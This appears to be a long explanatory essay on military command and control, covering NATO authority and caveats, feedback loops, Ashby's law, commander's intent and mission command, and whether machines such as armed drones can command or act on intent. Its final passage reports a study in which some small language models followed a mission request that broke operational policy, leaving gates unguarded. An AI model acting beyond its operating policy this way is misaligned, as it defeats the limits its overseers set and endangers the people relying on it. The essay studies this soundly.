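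In the afternoon the drones find guns on the far bank, with crews unloading shells but not yet firing. The brigade commander orders a strike. The squadron commander has to decline because of a national caveat, and nobody in the NATO chain can overrule him. Even if the North Atlantic Council loosened the rules of engagement for the whole operation, the caveat would remain until the squadron's own government lifted it. The brigade commander can ask for it to be lifted through the squadron's national chain, or use another country's artillery. She should first check whether the caveat also prevents the squadron from passing on the guns' location, since some countries might want that restriction too.

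If the squadron commander strikes anyway, the general cannot discipline him. NATO leaves that to the country that sent him.

The case becomes harder if a software update lets the drones recognise and attack vehicles without an operator. The definitions of the five degrees don't mention software settings. The general might regard switching the feature on as a detail of how the squadron does its mission, which she or the squadron commander could decide. But the caveat requires somebody to judge whether an attack on friendly troops is under way, and the feature would leave that judgement to the drone. On that reading, only the sending government can allow it. The second reading seems much better, but a government would be foolish to rely on it when it could address software in the terms of transfer.

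### Can a machine hold command?

The usual argument that a machine cannot hold command is that command includes responsibility, only someone who can answer for what happened can be responsible, and a machine cannot answer for anything.

Official doctrine supports the first premise, since both NATO and the U.S. Army build responsibility into command. Pigeau and McCann support it less than they seem to. In their model, a tyrant who refuses all responsibility still commands, though dangerously. So they cannot disqualify a machine for lacking responsibility, and must rely instead on their claim that only humans have enough creativity and purpose. That claim was reasonable for the software of 2002, but it is much weaker for software that drafts a plan and revises it when the plan fails. The Army's account of decision making has a similar weakness, because it describes a commander's intuition largely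 as recognising patterns from experience, which is one of the things software does best. The argument from responsibility is safer because it does not depend on limits to what software can do.

The second premise depends on what "answering" means. It can mean explaining oneself, and a machine can keep a log of what it detected and why it fired. It can also mean bearing the consequences, such as losing a command or going to prison. The law can hold something responsible that isn't human, as it does when it fines a company. Legislators could in principle do the same with a machine, though its owner would have to pay. Military doctrine would still rule out a machine commander, because it requires an individual person and excludes even a headquarters full of responsible people.

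As for the third premise, no army can demote a program in a way that matters to it. Engineers can retrain or withdraw the program, which may prevent further mistakes, and that is part of why armies punish soldiers. But nobody would tell the family in the farmhouse that retraining or withdrawing the program had held it accountable for the shelling.

The argument works for command as doctrine defines it, and it is partly true by definition. An army could change the definition, but it would then have a commander who could not be court-martialed, which is a good reason to keep the current one.

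The best objection is that all of this is true but hardly matters. Suppose twenty missiles are approaching a ship, and software chooses which to engage, in what order and with what. The captain holds command, but the software makes the decisions on which everyone's life depends. Pigeau and McCann describe one person telling another exactly when to start and stop shooting, and conclude that the first is commanding and the second is only controlling. If software tells a soldier when to shoot, the software has the first person's role.

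One reply is that the captain made the decision that counts when she switched the system on and set its limits. In Pigeau and McCann's scheme, command includes starting a process, stopping it and setting the conditions for both, while the software carries out a procedure. That description is fair if she understood what the system would do, chose limits that suited the situation, and could have chosen otherwise. If she pressed a button because the manual required it, she was also carrying out a procedure, which is control, and it is hard to identify anyone on the ship who was commanding.

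The argument from responsibility also omits a difference between delegating to a person and delegating to software. When a captain delegates a decision to a lieutenant, both answer for the result, and the lieutenant knows this while deciding. If she leaves the decision to software, she alone answers for a choice she may have had no time to see. The argument therefore identifies who is accountable, but it cannot establish that this person made the decision. An army that wants the accountable person to make the decision has to arrange that separately.

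### Subordinate, force or equipment

Even if a machine cannot command, a commander might still command it. The definitions of command do not classify machines, but doctrine offers three categories into which a machine could fit.

A drone is not a subordinate, although people talk as if it were when they call it a "teammate" or speak of delegating a task to it. NATO holds a subordinate responsible to the superior for a delegated task, and a machine cannot be responsible, for the reasons above. A machine also has no duty to act, and it cannot have the conversation that the company commander had about the damaged bridge unless somebody designed it to. Calling it a subordinate would also do harm, because a commander could then defend herself by showing that she had delegated properly to a competent junior.

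The squadron in the example is a force, so degrees of authority, transfers and caveats all apply to it, but only because it has people in it. If only its twelve drones remained, the general would have nobody to receive her order or to refuse a strike that the caveat forbids. The sending country would retain full command, which includes discipline, but drones cannot be disciplined. A country could still transfer a unit with few people and many drones, and these terms would still apply as long as one of those people had enough authority and information to speak for the unit.

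The drone could also be classed as equipment, which fits the texts best. The U.S. Army makes commanders responsible for the use and maintenance of resources, and holds that equipment exists to help people and formations do their work. On this view, the squadron commander uses the drone as he would use a gun, and nobody delegates anything to it. Whatever it hits is the result of his use. If it malfunctions, investigators will also want to talk to the people who built, tested and bought it. The main advantage of this classification is that it places no responsibility on the machine.

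The weakness in treating an armed drone as equipment, like a rifle, is that a rifle does not choose whom to shoot. Armies have some experience of equipment that acts for itself, because they use working dogs, which decide in a fraction of a second whether to bite. The handler answers for the dog. That is tolerable because he trained with it for months, has a fair idea of what it will do, and can restrain it with the lead. A commander who has to answer for an armed drone as equipment needs some equivalent of that training, predictability and restraint.

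## Control as direction, feedback and correction

"Control" can mean a degree of authority over a force, as in operational control. It can also mean regulating what a force does, which involves finding out what it is doing, comparing that with what the commander wanted, and changing something if the two differ. The officer in charge of the drone squadron by the river kept his authority all afternoon, but he had control in the second sense only if he knew where his drones were and could turn them round.

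The U.S. Army uses the regulating sense. It defines control as the "regulation of forces and warfighting functions" to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. The elements of control are direction, feedback, information and communication. Broadly, control helps a commander judge how the actual situation compares with the desired end state and whether the plan needs adjusting to bring them together.

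A thermostat does much the same for a room, but it cannot detect that everyone has gone home and the heating no longer serves a purpose. A commander who sees that her aim no longer serves a purpose can change it or ask her superior for a new one.

The U.S. Army considers control more science than art because staffs can measure much of what it involves, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns and how long an order takes to carry out. The commander still needs judgement to decide how closely to watch a particular subordinate and how much delay to expect. Control becomes more complex at each higher echelon, while many aspects of command stay much the same.

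### Two senses in one NATO paragraph

NATO's 2025 volume on operations combines the two senses of control in one paragraph. It first describes control as authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations not normally under the commander. It then describes control as a "capability" to bring the other joint functions together. In the next sentence, control "ensures that operations are progressing in the determined direction" and that the force changes course in time if necessary.

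A person can have either the authority or the ability to regulate without having the other. If B Company's borrowed engineers drive out of radio range, the company commander keeps her authority over them but cannot correct what they do. A watch officer at brigade, with no authority of his own, may see on a screen that a truck has missed its turning and get it back on its route.

In its next paragraph, NATO describes the staff as doing a large share of the daily work of control. That makes sense if control means regulation, which is largely watching, comparing and warning, but if it means authority, the staff must be using the commander's. The ambiguity could also cause trouble in a contract. If a government asked for "control" over a drone and cited NATO's paragraph, a manufacturer could argue that naming someone on an organisation chart met the requirement.

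"Ensures" is also too strong. A headquarters can notice that an operation is going wrong and try to correct it, but the enemy is trying to prevent the correction.

### The Marine Corps' version

The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Command and Control* (MCDP 6, 1996), which is still current, defines control more narrowly. Command is the exercise of authority, and control is "feedback about the effects of the action taken", which returns to the commander and changes what she does next. This feedback brings the whole force under control, including the commander. In the traditional view, by contrast, commanders impose both command and control on their subordinates.

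The endnotes to MCDP 6 trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who applied it to command. They also quote the official American definition of the time, which was quite different from feedback and described control as "physical or psychological pressures" to make people respond as directed.

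The U.S. Marine Corps manual calls it a delusion to think that commanders can control a war with any precision. A pilot controls an aircraft, but a flight leader does not fly the other pilots' aircraft, and nobody controls the weather or the enemy. War is a complex system, in which each part reacts to the others and a small cause can have a large effect. The manual therefore recommends a looser kind of influence, more like cooperating on a basketball team than moving chess pieces.

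This is true of war as a whole, but it applies to some parts of war more than others. The U.S. Marine Corps itself accepts that some control must be so quick and precise that only computers can provide it, such as guiding a missile in flight. Controlling a drone on a fixed route is close to this, while controlling a drone that searches for targets among people hiding from it is closer to the flight leader's problem.

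The Marine Corps' definition also leaves correction out of "control". A general who watches live video of her own guns shelling the wrong village while every radio is dead has excellent feedback, but hardly anyone would say she has control. The Marine Corps could fairly reply that correction belongs to command, and that the two words only make sense together. But an engineer who built a system to its definition of control alone would build one that could monitor errors but not correct them.

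### The loop and its tools

Marines learn the process as Boyd's OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Acting includes supervising and monitoring the results, which leads back to observing. The aim is to complete the loop faster than the enemy, so that his actions fit the situation less and less. The U.S. Marine Corps concedes that the loop is a simplification. It is also incomplete for judging control, because none of its four steps identifies what the commander should compare the situation with. Breakdowns in control are easier to locate in a loop with six steps: set a standard, direct, observe, report, compare and correct.

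In the bridge example, the standard was that the brigade's trucks should cross at dawn. The U.S. Army sets such standards mainly through the end state in the commander's intent, which describes the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. Standard-setting fails when subordinates get a task without a purpose. The U.S. Marine Corps publication MCDP 6 opens with a fictional battle in which Lieutenant Connors has to attack a hill at half past three without knowing why it matters. Connors can therefore check whether she has reached the hill but not whether being there does any good.

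The U.S. Army defines directing as communicating information about a decision that starts and governs what subordinates do. The main tools are plans, orders and execution matrices, which are tables of who does what and when. Orders can get lost or arrive late, and people can also receive them but disregard them. This happened in May 1940, when German armoured columns had to squeeze through the Ardennes forest on a tight road timetable. Some commanders felt that their assigned routes restricted them too much, and march discipline suffered. On the second morning, General von Kleist blamed the problems mainly on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if things got worse.

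A commander cannot observe everything, so she lists the few facts she needs for the decisions she expects to make. The U.S. Army calls these the commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs). Some concern the enemy and the surroundings, and others concern her own troops and supplies. A useful CCIR at the bridge would have been whether it could bear a loaded truck. The Army wants the list short so that the staff can remember it.

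A short list leaves out whatever nobody foresaw. The U.S. Army uses the term "exceptional information" for urgent news that would have been on the list if anyone had thought of it. Subordinates must report it to the commander immediately, and should report when in doubt. But they can only recognise it if they understand what the commander is trying to achieve, so this part of the loop relies on the judgement of quite junior people.

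Sensors can also misidentify what they detect. In the Marine story, a headquarters screen shows what look like enemy helicopters flying along a single route for six hours. The intelligence chief has had someone check and knows they are power lines blowing in the wind.

The commander can also go and look for herself. The U.S. Army recommends personal visits to subordinates and critical points to gauge the condition of units and their leaders. The U.S. Marine Corps quotes Yshayahor Gavish, an Israeli general of the 1967 war, who thought there was no alternative to "looking into a subordinate's eyes". But a commander at one river crossing cannot see the other, and she may lose track of the battle as a whole.

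The U.S. Marine Corps warns that each headquarters a report passes through on its way up delays and distorts it a little. The person at the top also loses the observer's sense of how reliable the information is, and a polished display can make a guess look like a fact. In a story the Corps uses to illustrate this, a Captain Takashima asks a nervous lieutenant by radio whether his platoon is in position. The lieutenant answers, "Er, roger . . . pretty much", and the captain correctly takes this to mean no. Had the lieutenant been filling in a status box on a screen, he would probably have ticked "yes".

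People are slow to pass on bad news. The U.S. Army holds commanders partly to blame and says that those whose subordinates are reluctant to share bad news will work from faulty assumptions. Demanding more reports does not necessarily help, because a unit swamped with requests may fail to answer the most important one, and the headquarters must still read the other answers. The Army also tells commanders to assume that the enemy will disrupt their communications.

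A commander can get around a slow or unreliable reporting chain by using a directed telescope, a trusted person or a sensor that observes one thing and reports directly to the commander. Captain Takashima, for example, sends his gunnery sergeant to see what is really happening to the lieutenant's platoon. The U.S. Marine Corps advises using such observers only to supplement normal reports, because subordinates who feel spied on may stop trusting their commander.

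Another is to let commanders hear each other's reports. On 17 January 1991, in Saudi Arabia, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks of the US VII Corps heard over the radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border. Within seconds, the commander of his aviation brigade reported that he had alerted two helicopter battalions, which could respond within half an hour. The commander of the nearest cavalry regiment then said he had ordered a unit forward to make contact. In the US Army's account, both acted on what they had overheard, without waiting for Franks to tell them.

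For this comparison, staff officers keep running estimates, which are continually updated assessments of the situation and of what is still feasible. They also maintain a common operational picture, a shared display of the information that several headquarters need. The U.S. Army admits that this picture is often late or wrong, and that enemy deception can make it worse. People also resist changing their minds, and the U.S. Marine Corps notes that revising a mental image of a battle is hard under the stress of combat, even when new reports contradict it.

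In operations assessment, a headquarters makes this comparison more systematically to work out whether the operation as a whole is achieving its aims. NATO covers assessment at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and links it to risk management. The U.S. Army used to have a separate publication on assessment and has since added material from it to FM 5-0, its planning manual.

Assessment staffs commonly distinguish measures of performance, which show whether units did their tasks, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether the situation changed as intended. B Company took the bridge on time, so it would have done very well on performance, but badly on effectiveness because the trucks could not use the bridge. Assessment goes wrong when staffs choose measures because they are easy to count. In Vietnam, US headquarters tracked the number of enemy dead for years, and the figure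 was a poor guide to whether they were winning.

Correction usually takes the form of a fragmentary order, a short order that changes part of an existing one. Correction also requires an alternative, such as the ford upstream. The U.S. Army therefore expects control to produce options for responding as well as warnings that a change is needed. Correction fails if the person who sees the problem lacks the authority to fix it and cannot reach anyone who does. The battalion commander at the bridge had no authority over the brigade's trucks, but he could call brigade.

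Control can also fail because headquarters is too attached to its plan to act on accurate reports. Lieutenant Connors reports twice that the hill is deserted and that there is no need to shell it. A change would upset the battalion's timetable, so the guns shell it for five minutes anyway. She then walks up the hill and reports "mission accomplished".

### Why a commander has to check

The U.S. Army wants commanders to give subordinates as much freedom as the situation allows. But commanders remain responsible after they delegate, so the Army also requires them to check on their subordinates and give direction and guidance where needed.

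The conclusion doesn't quite follow from responsibility alone. An insurance company has to pay for a fire, but it has no duty to watch for one. A commander, by contrast, answers for failures she could have prevented, and under NATO's account of accountability she has a duty to act. She can't act on a problem she hasn't heard about, and her subordinates may not be able to see that there is one. The company commander at the bridge could tell that the span was damaged but had no way of knowing whether the brigade had another route.

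Checking takes time and can damage trust. A battalion commander who radios every ten minutes interrupts people who are busy fighting, and they will soon wait for his call before acting. The U.S. Army tells commanders to request only the information they need for decisions. In training, where mistakes do less harm, it wants commanders to let subordinates find their own solutions and to intervene only to avoid a serious problem. This also shows commanders how far they can trust each subordinate later.

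The duty to check has no fixed frequency, and it would be hard to set one. A sensible commander will check more often where an unnoticed mistake could quickly do a lot of harm, or where she doesn't know the subordinate well. She can leave much of the checking to her staff, although the U.S. Army insists that commanders take an active part in control themselves. At the very least, the officer on the night shift needs to know when to wake her.

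The same reasoning applies more strongly to a drone that selects its own targets because, unlike a subordinate, it cannot be expected to report doubts.

### How quickly the loop must work

A correct order can still arrive too late. The U.S. Army tells planners to allow extra time for the delays that always occur. It also warns that larger formations take longer to finish a task and so need earlier decisions.

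A simple formula, offered as an illustration and not as doctrine, shows what is at stake. Let *r* be the rate at which an error grows, *T* the time from the start of the error until a correction takes effect, and *M* the largest error anyone can tolerate. Control holds only while

*r* × *T* ≤ *M*

If a drone drifts off its route at 15 metres per second and has a margin of 500 metres, somebody must correct it within about 33 seconds (500 ÷ 15).

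Every delay in the loop uses up part of those 33 seconds. In the worst case, the drone has just sent its position when the drift starts and will not send another for 10 seconds. The signal takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 8 to notice the drift and 6 to decide what to do, her command takes 2 to reach the drone, and the drone takes 5 to respond. These delays total 33 seconds, and by then the drone is 495 metres off course. If she must first spend a minute on the phone with a legal adviser, it will be nearly 1.4 kilometres off. If she is watching twelve drones in turn for five seconds each, each drone can go unwatched for almost a minute, which is long enough to drift well beyond the margin.

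The formula holds only if the error starts at zero and grows at a constant rate. A drone already 200 metres off course can drift only another 300 metres, so the limit falls to 20 seconds. Other errors multiply, as when ten enemy soldiers have crossed a river and their number doubles every hour. If the company on the near bank can deal with eighty, it has three hours before they reach that number. After two hours there are only forty, and headquarters staff could easily think they had plenty of time.

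Some errors leave no room for correction. No feedback loop is fast enough to help when a missile hits a bus, so preventing such an error depends on someone setting suitable limits beforehand or deciding not to fire.

A slow feedback loop can also make things worse. The operator steers the drone left, sees no change because her picture is ten seconds old, and steers left again. By the time the picture shows the first turn, the drone has gone too far left. Lieutenant Connors has a similar problem on foot, where her orders keep coming too late and she usually arrives as someone else's shelling is ending.

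Waiting for better information also makes *T* longer. The U.S. Marine Corps regards the tension between uncertainty and time as the fundamental challenge of command and control, because old information goes stale while a headquarters collects new information.

According to the U.S. Army, Napoleon handled the delay well at Austerlitz on 2 December 1805. He had given up the Pratzen Heights to tempt the Russians and Austrians into attacking his right, and two divisions under Marshal Soult were hidden nearby, ready to retake the heights. At a quarter to nine he asked Soult how long he would need to reach the top. Soult said less than twenty minutes, and Napoleon waited another quarter of an hour before giving the order at nine. Soult had the heights by half past. He had been impatient to attack, but Napoleon knew how long the move would take and could see most of the enemy marching away from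 the heights.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A fast loop does not help a commander who has no suitable response available. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early writer on cybernetics, studied this problem in general terms. His law of requisite variety came out of work on regulation in biology, as he explained in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958). He only later realised that it was related to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove.

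"Variety" here means the number of different states something can be in. A regulator faces a disturbance and chooses a response, and the two together produce an outcome. In the simplest version of the law, any one response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. Say there are nine disturbances and three responses. Each response can lead to a particular outcome for only one disturbance, so three responses can lead to that outcome for at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances must therefore produce at least three different outcomes, however cleverly the regulator chooses. In general,

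number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to get the same outcome every time. The usual summary is "only variety can destroy variety". This connects to Shannon's work because a correction cannot remove more error than the information it carries. An operator who can only tell a drone to "continue" or "abort" conveys at most one bit with each message, even if she understands the situation perfectly.

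A biographical page, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory". As a theorem, it doesn't need empirical testing, but its assumptions may not fit an army well.

One response can deal with many different disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference article on Ashby's law, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet manages to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. Similarly, a trench protects a soldier against bullets, shell fragments and mortar bombs, and he doesn't need to know which is coming.

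Variety is also hard to calculate. Nobody can list all the situations a brigade might face, and the enemy keeps creating new ones. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, describes attempts to apply the law to human institutions as arguably "more art than science". Any figure given for a brigade's variety is probably just a count of what appears on its organisation chart.

A brigade also has thousands of regulators. Most problems with lost trucks, wet radios and blocked lanes never reach the brigade commander, because someone lower down solves them. The U.S. Marine Corps quotes van Creveld's argument that an organisation short of information can either process more of it or redesign itself and its task to need less. A regulator in Ashby's law has a similar choice, though it concerns responses rather than information. It can add responses or reduce the disturbances that reach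 it. Delegation does some of both, but it does not guarantee that the responses will fit together, as von Kleist found in the Ardennes.

An army therefore can't use Ashby's law to work out how many staff officers or options it needs, but it can use the law to spot a commander or operator who has too few. If aborting always sends the drone safely home, the operator with only "continue" and "abort" may have enough options, and her position is much like the bacterium's. But if an aborted drone drops out of the sky, and it is above B Company when it picks the wrong target, neither message gives a tolerable result. A faster radio link would not help her. She needs a third option, such as sending the drone back over the river.

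## Commander's intent, mission orders and guidelines

No order can cover everything that might go wrong. Armies therefore give subordinates the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for, so that they can work out a response themselves when the plan no longer fits the situation.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The U.S. Army uses the joint definition, in which the commander's intent is a "clear and concise expression" of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The purpose explains how the operation serves the higher commander's aims. The end state describes how the commander wants her own troops to stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilians when the operation ends. An intent may also list key tasks that the force as a whole, rather than any particular unit, must do to reach that end state, such as holding a piece of ground.

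For the river crossing, the brigade commander's intent might read like this:

> The division attacks north tomorrow and needs our fuel and ammunition. We must find and hold a crossing that can take loaded trucks, and keep the enemy from firing on it. When we finish, the trucks are across, no enemy can fire on the crossing, and the townspeople can use it again.

This paragraph doesn't mention the road bridge, so a company commander who finds the bridge damaged can tell that a ford would work just as well and that an undamaged footbridge would be useless.

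The U.S. Army wants commanders to write their intent personally, keep it to a brief paragraph and deliver it face to face if possible, so that subordinates can ask what it means. Soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British Fourteenth Army in Burma, claimed that he never wrote a whole operation order during the war, but he always drafted the intention paragraph himself.

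Armies differ over whether an intent should also describe the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian definition, which includes purpose, method and end state. Including the method makes an intent easier to follow while the plan works, but the method is also the part most likely to be out of date by the time anyone needs the intent.

### Mission orders and guidelines

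A mission order tells subordinates what result to achieve and lets them decide how to achieve it. The U.S. Army describes it as a technique for writing orders, not a separate type of order. It contains the mission, the intent, an outline of how the units' efforts fit together, each unit's task and its purpose, and as few coordinating instructions as possible. It can be short because it leaves out anything that standard procedures already cover or that everyone in the force knows.

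The idea was already in the US Army's 1905 field regulations, which said an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's own authority, "but nothing more". If the situation might change before the order arrived, or the officer issuing it could not foresee the circumstances, the regulations recommended a letter of guidance that stressed the objective and left open how to achieve it.

Guidelines to a staff, by contrast, need to cover such things as which options to prepare and which decisions to bring to the commander. A good guideline for the brigade staff would be to look for a second crossing before anyone asks for one, but it would not let a staff officer send B Company there on his own authority.

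### Intent as a goal and as a limit

Subordinates use the commander's intent to decide what to pursue when their orders no longer make sense. The intent also limits how far they may depart from those orders. The U.S. Army uses the term "disciplined initiative" for acting within the intent. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report when they can. They have a duty to do this, not just permission. The Army's 1941 field regulations warned that inaction would earn "more severe censure" than an error of judgement.

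Before departing from the plan, a subordinate must consider whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If there is time, she should contact her commander first. If she cannot reach him, or the opportunity will pass before he answers, doctrine requires her to act. If she is unsure whether to call or act, she should act, as long as she stays within the intent.

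The Army's favourite example is the invasion of Sicily. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones, where they were meant to form a buffer ahead of the landings from the sea. Small groups who had lost their units, and often their officers, attacked whatever German or Italian positions they came across, cut telephone lines and blocked roads. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the real number. The U.S. Army, which took this account from a popular military website, gives the paratroopers much of the credit for the whole operation. That may be too generous, but they clearly did much of what the landing force needed from them despite landing in the wrong places.

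The more broadly a commander states the intent, the more it helps subordinates deal with unexpected events, but the less it restrains them. "Get the trucks across" would justify the company commander in borrowing a ferry, but on a bad reading it would also justify shelling a village that overlooks the ford. To rule out the shelling, armies rely on law, rules of engagement, boundaries and the officer's own sense of what her commander would never want.

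### Grant's letter to Sherman

On 4 April 1864, soon after taking command of all the Union armies in the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, who commanded in the west. Grant reprinted the letter in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*. He wanted all the Union armies to work together towards a common centre. Sherman was to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, get as far as he could into enemy country and damage its war resources. Grant set out this work without a plan of campaign and left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but he asked to see Sherman's plan as soon as possible.

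Sherman replied on 10 April with a plan and an account of what he thought Grant wanted. As the U.S. Army quotes him, he understood that they were all "to act in a common plan", and he promised not to let side issues draw him away from Johnston. He also worked out that he had to keep Johnston too busy to send any troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant had not spelled this out in the passage that gave Sherman his task. If Sherman had only repeated Grant's words, Grant would have known that the letter had arrived, but not that Sherman had understood it.

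The letter is harder to use as a model than it looks, though, because a stranger would have learned much less from the same few sentences. Grant later explained that he had not been more specific because the two men had already talked the plans over. They had also fought together for two years.

An intent with two aims needs some indication of which comes first. Grant's had none, and by the autumn the two aims conflicted. Sherman had taken Atlanta, but the Confederate army, now under John Bell Hood, was still in the field and heading for Tennessee. Instead of chasing Hood, Sherman wanted to march to the coast, wrecking railways and supplies as he went. That would damage the enemy's resources but leave its army unbroken. He argued his case by telegraph rather than treating the April letter as permission, and Grant, who had first wanted Hood dealt with, agreed in early November. Other Union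 troops under George Thomas shattered Hood's army at Nashville in December.

### Moltke and Auftragstaktik

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the German idea of *Auftragstaktik*, literally mission tactics. In the standard story, Napoleon's defeat of the Prussians at Jena led reformers to conclude that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan reached with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He thought a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and soon had more than he could do. German regulations adopted these views in 1888.

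Historians find this account too simple. The word *Auftragstaktik* spread only in the 1890s, partly through opponents who feared that units would lose cohesion, and German officers argued about the idea for decades. The Swiss historian Marco Sigg compared the theory with German practice up to 1945 and found that subordinates' actual freedom varied considerably. Von Kleist's threat of the death penalty over a road timetable in 1940 fits Sigg's finding better than the traditional account. American interest in the late 1970s also drew heavily on former German generals, who had reasons to praise their own methods. The U.S. Army's account also contains factual errors, dating Jena to 1809 instead of 1806 and calling the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 "Franco-Russian".

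This history suggests that an army cannot adopt mission command just by adding a paragraph to its orders, though it doesn't show whether mission command works today. The German approach, at its best, relied on long common training and on superiors who knew their subordinates well. Commander's intent entered the US Army's operations manual in 1982. The 1993 edition set out what the statement of intent should contain but did not discuss trust or personal knowledge of subordinates. The current manual restores mutual trust as one of seven principles.

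### How tightly to control

The U.S. Army defines mission command as an approach that lets subordinates make decisions and act in a way "appropriate to the situation". It leaves the commander to decide what is appropriate at an acceptable level of risk, so mission command does not mean giving everyone as much freedom as possible.

In setting the level of control, a commander has to consider how closely her units must synchronise, what the enemy can do, how much is at risk, and how clear the law and ethics of the situation are. She also has to consider how well her people have trained, how far she trusts them, and whether they understand the situation as she does. The Army gives no weights for these factors, and it expects her to keep adjusting the level of control as things change.

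An air assault, in which helicopters carry troops into battle, needs tight control. Artillery has to stop firing on the landing zone just before the helicopters arrive, and each group has to make way for the next. A company commander who diverts on the way in to a quieter-looking field two kilometres east could fly into her own side's shells. Once the troops are on the ground, the plan can be much looser.

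In a pursuit, the enemy is retreating and the aim is to keep him from recovering. A company that finds an unguarded bridge has to take it at once, because the enemy may blow it up before permission arrives. Detailed synchronisation would slow the fastest units to the pace of the slowest.

River crossings, like air assaults, are among the operations that need tight control. The brigade would therefore give its trucks exact crossing times but let B Company decide how to hold the far bank.

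The considerations can also conflict. Suppose a pursuit reaches a crowded town where fleeing soldiers mix with civilians. The need for speed still favours loose control, but the legal ambiguity favours tight control. The commander might keep one decision for herself, such as whether to fire artillery into the town, and leave the rest to her subordinates. That seems better than setting one level of control for the whole operation.

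Control can also be too loose. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan told a unit commander, in effect, to reach the Suez Canal in 48 hours and not to ask for more men or vehicles. At one point a brigade stood and watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later regretted the lack of strong control. The Israeli brigades had the "centralized intent and decentralized execution" that NATO uses to sum up mission command, but they lacked enough coordination to help each other.

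### Does intent get through?

Armies have put far more work into writing statements of intent than into finding out whether anyone understands them. The American psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 such statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at a US training centre was proud of his long statement, which consisted mostly of instructions to each battalion. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify it, he lost patience and named the one thing that had to go right for the neighbouring force to get through, which was a better statement of intent than the written one.

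Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, published a test in 2000. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and had a week to write his own order from it, including an intent statement. His four company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief them back to him. The commanders believed they were only practising orders.

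Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something kept the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide them in both cases. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do, and each company commander, without knowing that answer, said what he would do.

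This produced 32 decisions. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them, or 53 per cent, matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right answer by luck. In another three, the two commanders' answers differed substantially, but the battalion commander had accepted the decision because his subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Shattuck excluded all six, leaving 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

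The lower figure is probably too harsh as a measure of mission command, because doctrine lets a subordinate choose his own way of achieving the result. A different answer that his commander accepts is arguably a success. Removing only the lucky guesses leaves 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. By any of these counts, intent failed to get through about half the time or more, even with a written order, a briefing, two weeks and no enemy fire.

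With only 32 decisions in the sample, chance could easily shift the figure by 15 percentage points either way. The decisions are also not fully independent, because each company commander made two of them. The study measured whether decisions matched what the battalion commander wanted, not whether they would have worked, so some mismatches may have been better ideas.

Officers who matched their commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They also went back to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who missed the intent generally did not mention the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission after events had made it obsolete, and others would not act without more information. In some cases the company commander and battalion commander meant different things by the same doctrinal term, such as "delay".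 The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Those who had served longer did no better, but with only 16 officers, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Practice seems to help. Forty-nine Army company leadership teams, with 166 soldiers in all, later used a scenario-based exercise to discuss their commander's unstated intent. Their interpretations were closer after two hours.

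The U.S. Army admitted in 2019 that its leaders held differing expectations of mission command, which points to a wider gap between doctrine and practice. People inside the Army have continued to complain of centralisation and of endless guidance on how to do things. Sjøgren and Nilsson, cited by Hepworth and colleagues, found that most Western armed forces claim to follow mission command but differ considerably in how they carry it out.

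### Can a machine act on intent?

Doctrine assumes that the person who receives a commander's intent is competent, shares mutual trust with the commander, understands the situation in roughly the same way, and will report when something changes. A machine would need these qualities or some substitute for them.

Hepworth and colleagues reproduce ratings that Bunker made in 2020. Bunker judged that machines could meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust, and gave a "yes and no" to intent, mission orders, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. These ratings predate language models that can take an order in plain English and plan from it. The "yes" on risk acceptance also looks too generous. Software can calculate a risk very well, but only a person who has to answer for the risk afterwards can accept it.

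There is little direct evidence on competence. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a test in which four small language models, with two to eight billion parameters, received ten commands expressing a mission intent. The experimenters scored the responses by two standards. A response that broke operational policy always failed the strict standard, but could still pass the more lenient one if it preserved the overall aim.

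Some models did what the user asked and broke the policy. In response to one request, they sent several agents to a site's east gate and left other gates uncovered. Commander's intent is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake, since a sensible guard commander knows without being told that the other gates still need watching. Other models changed or refused unsafe instructions to stay within policy, which is close to what a disciplined subordinate would do.

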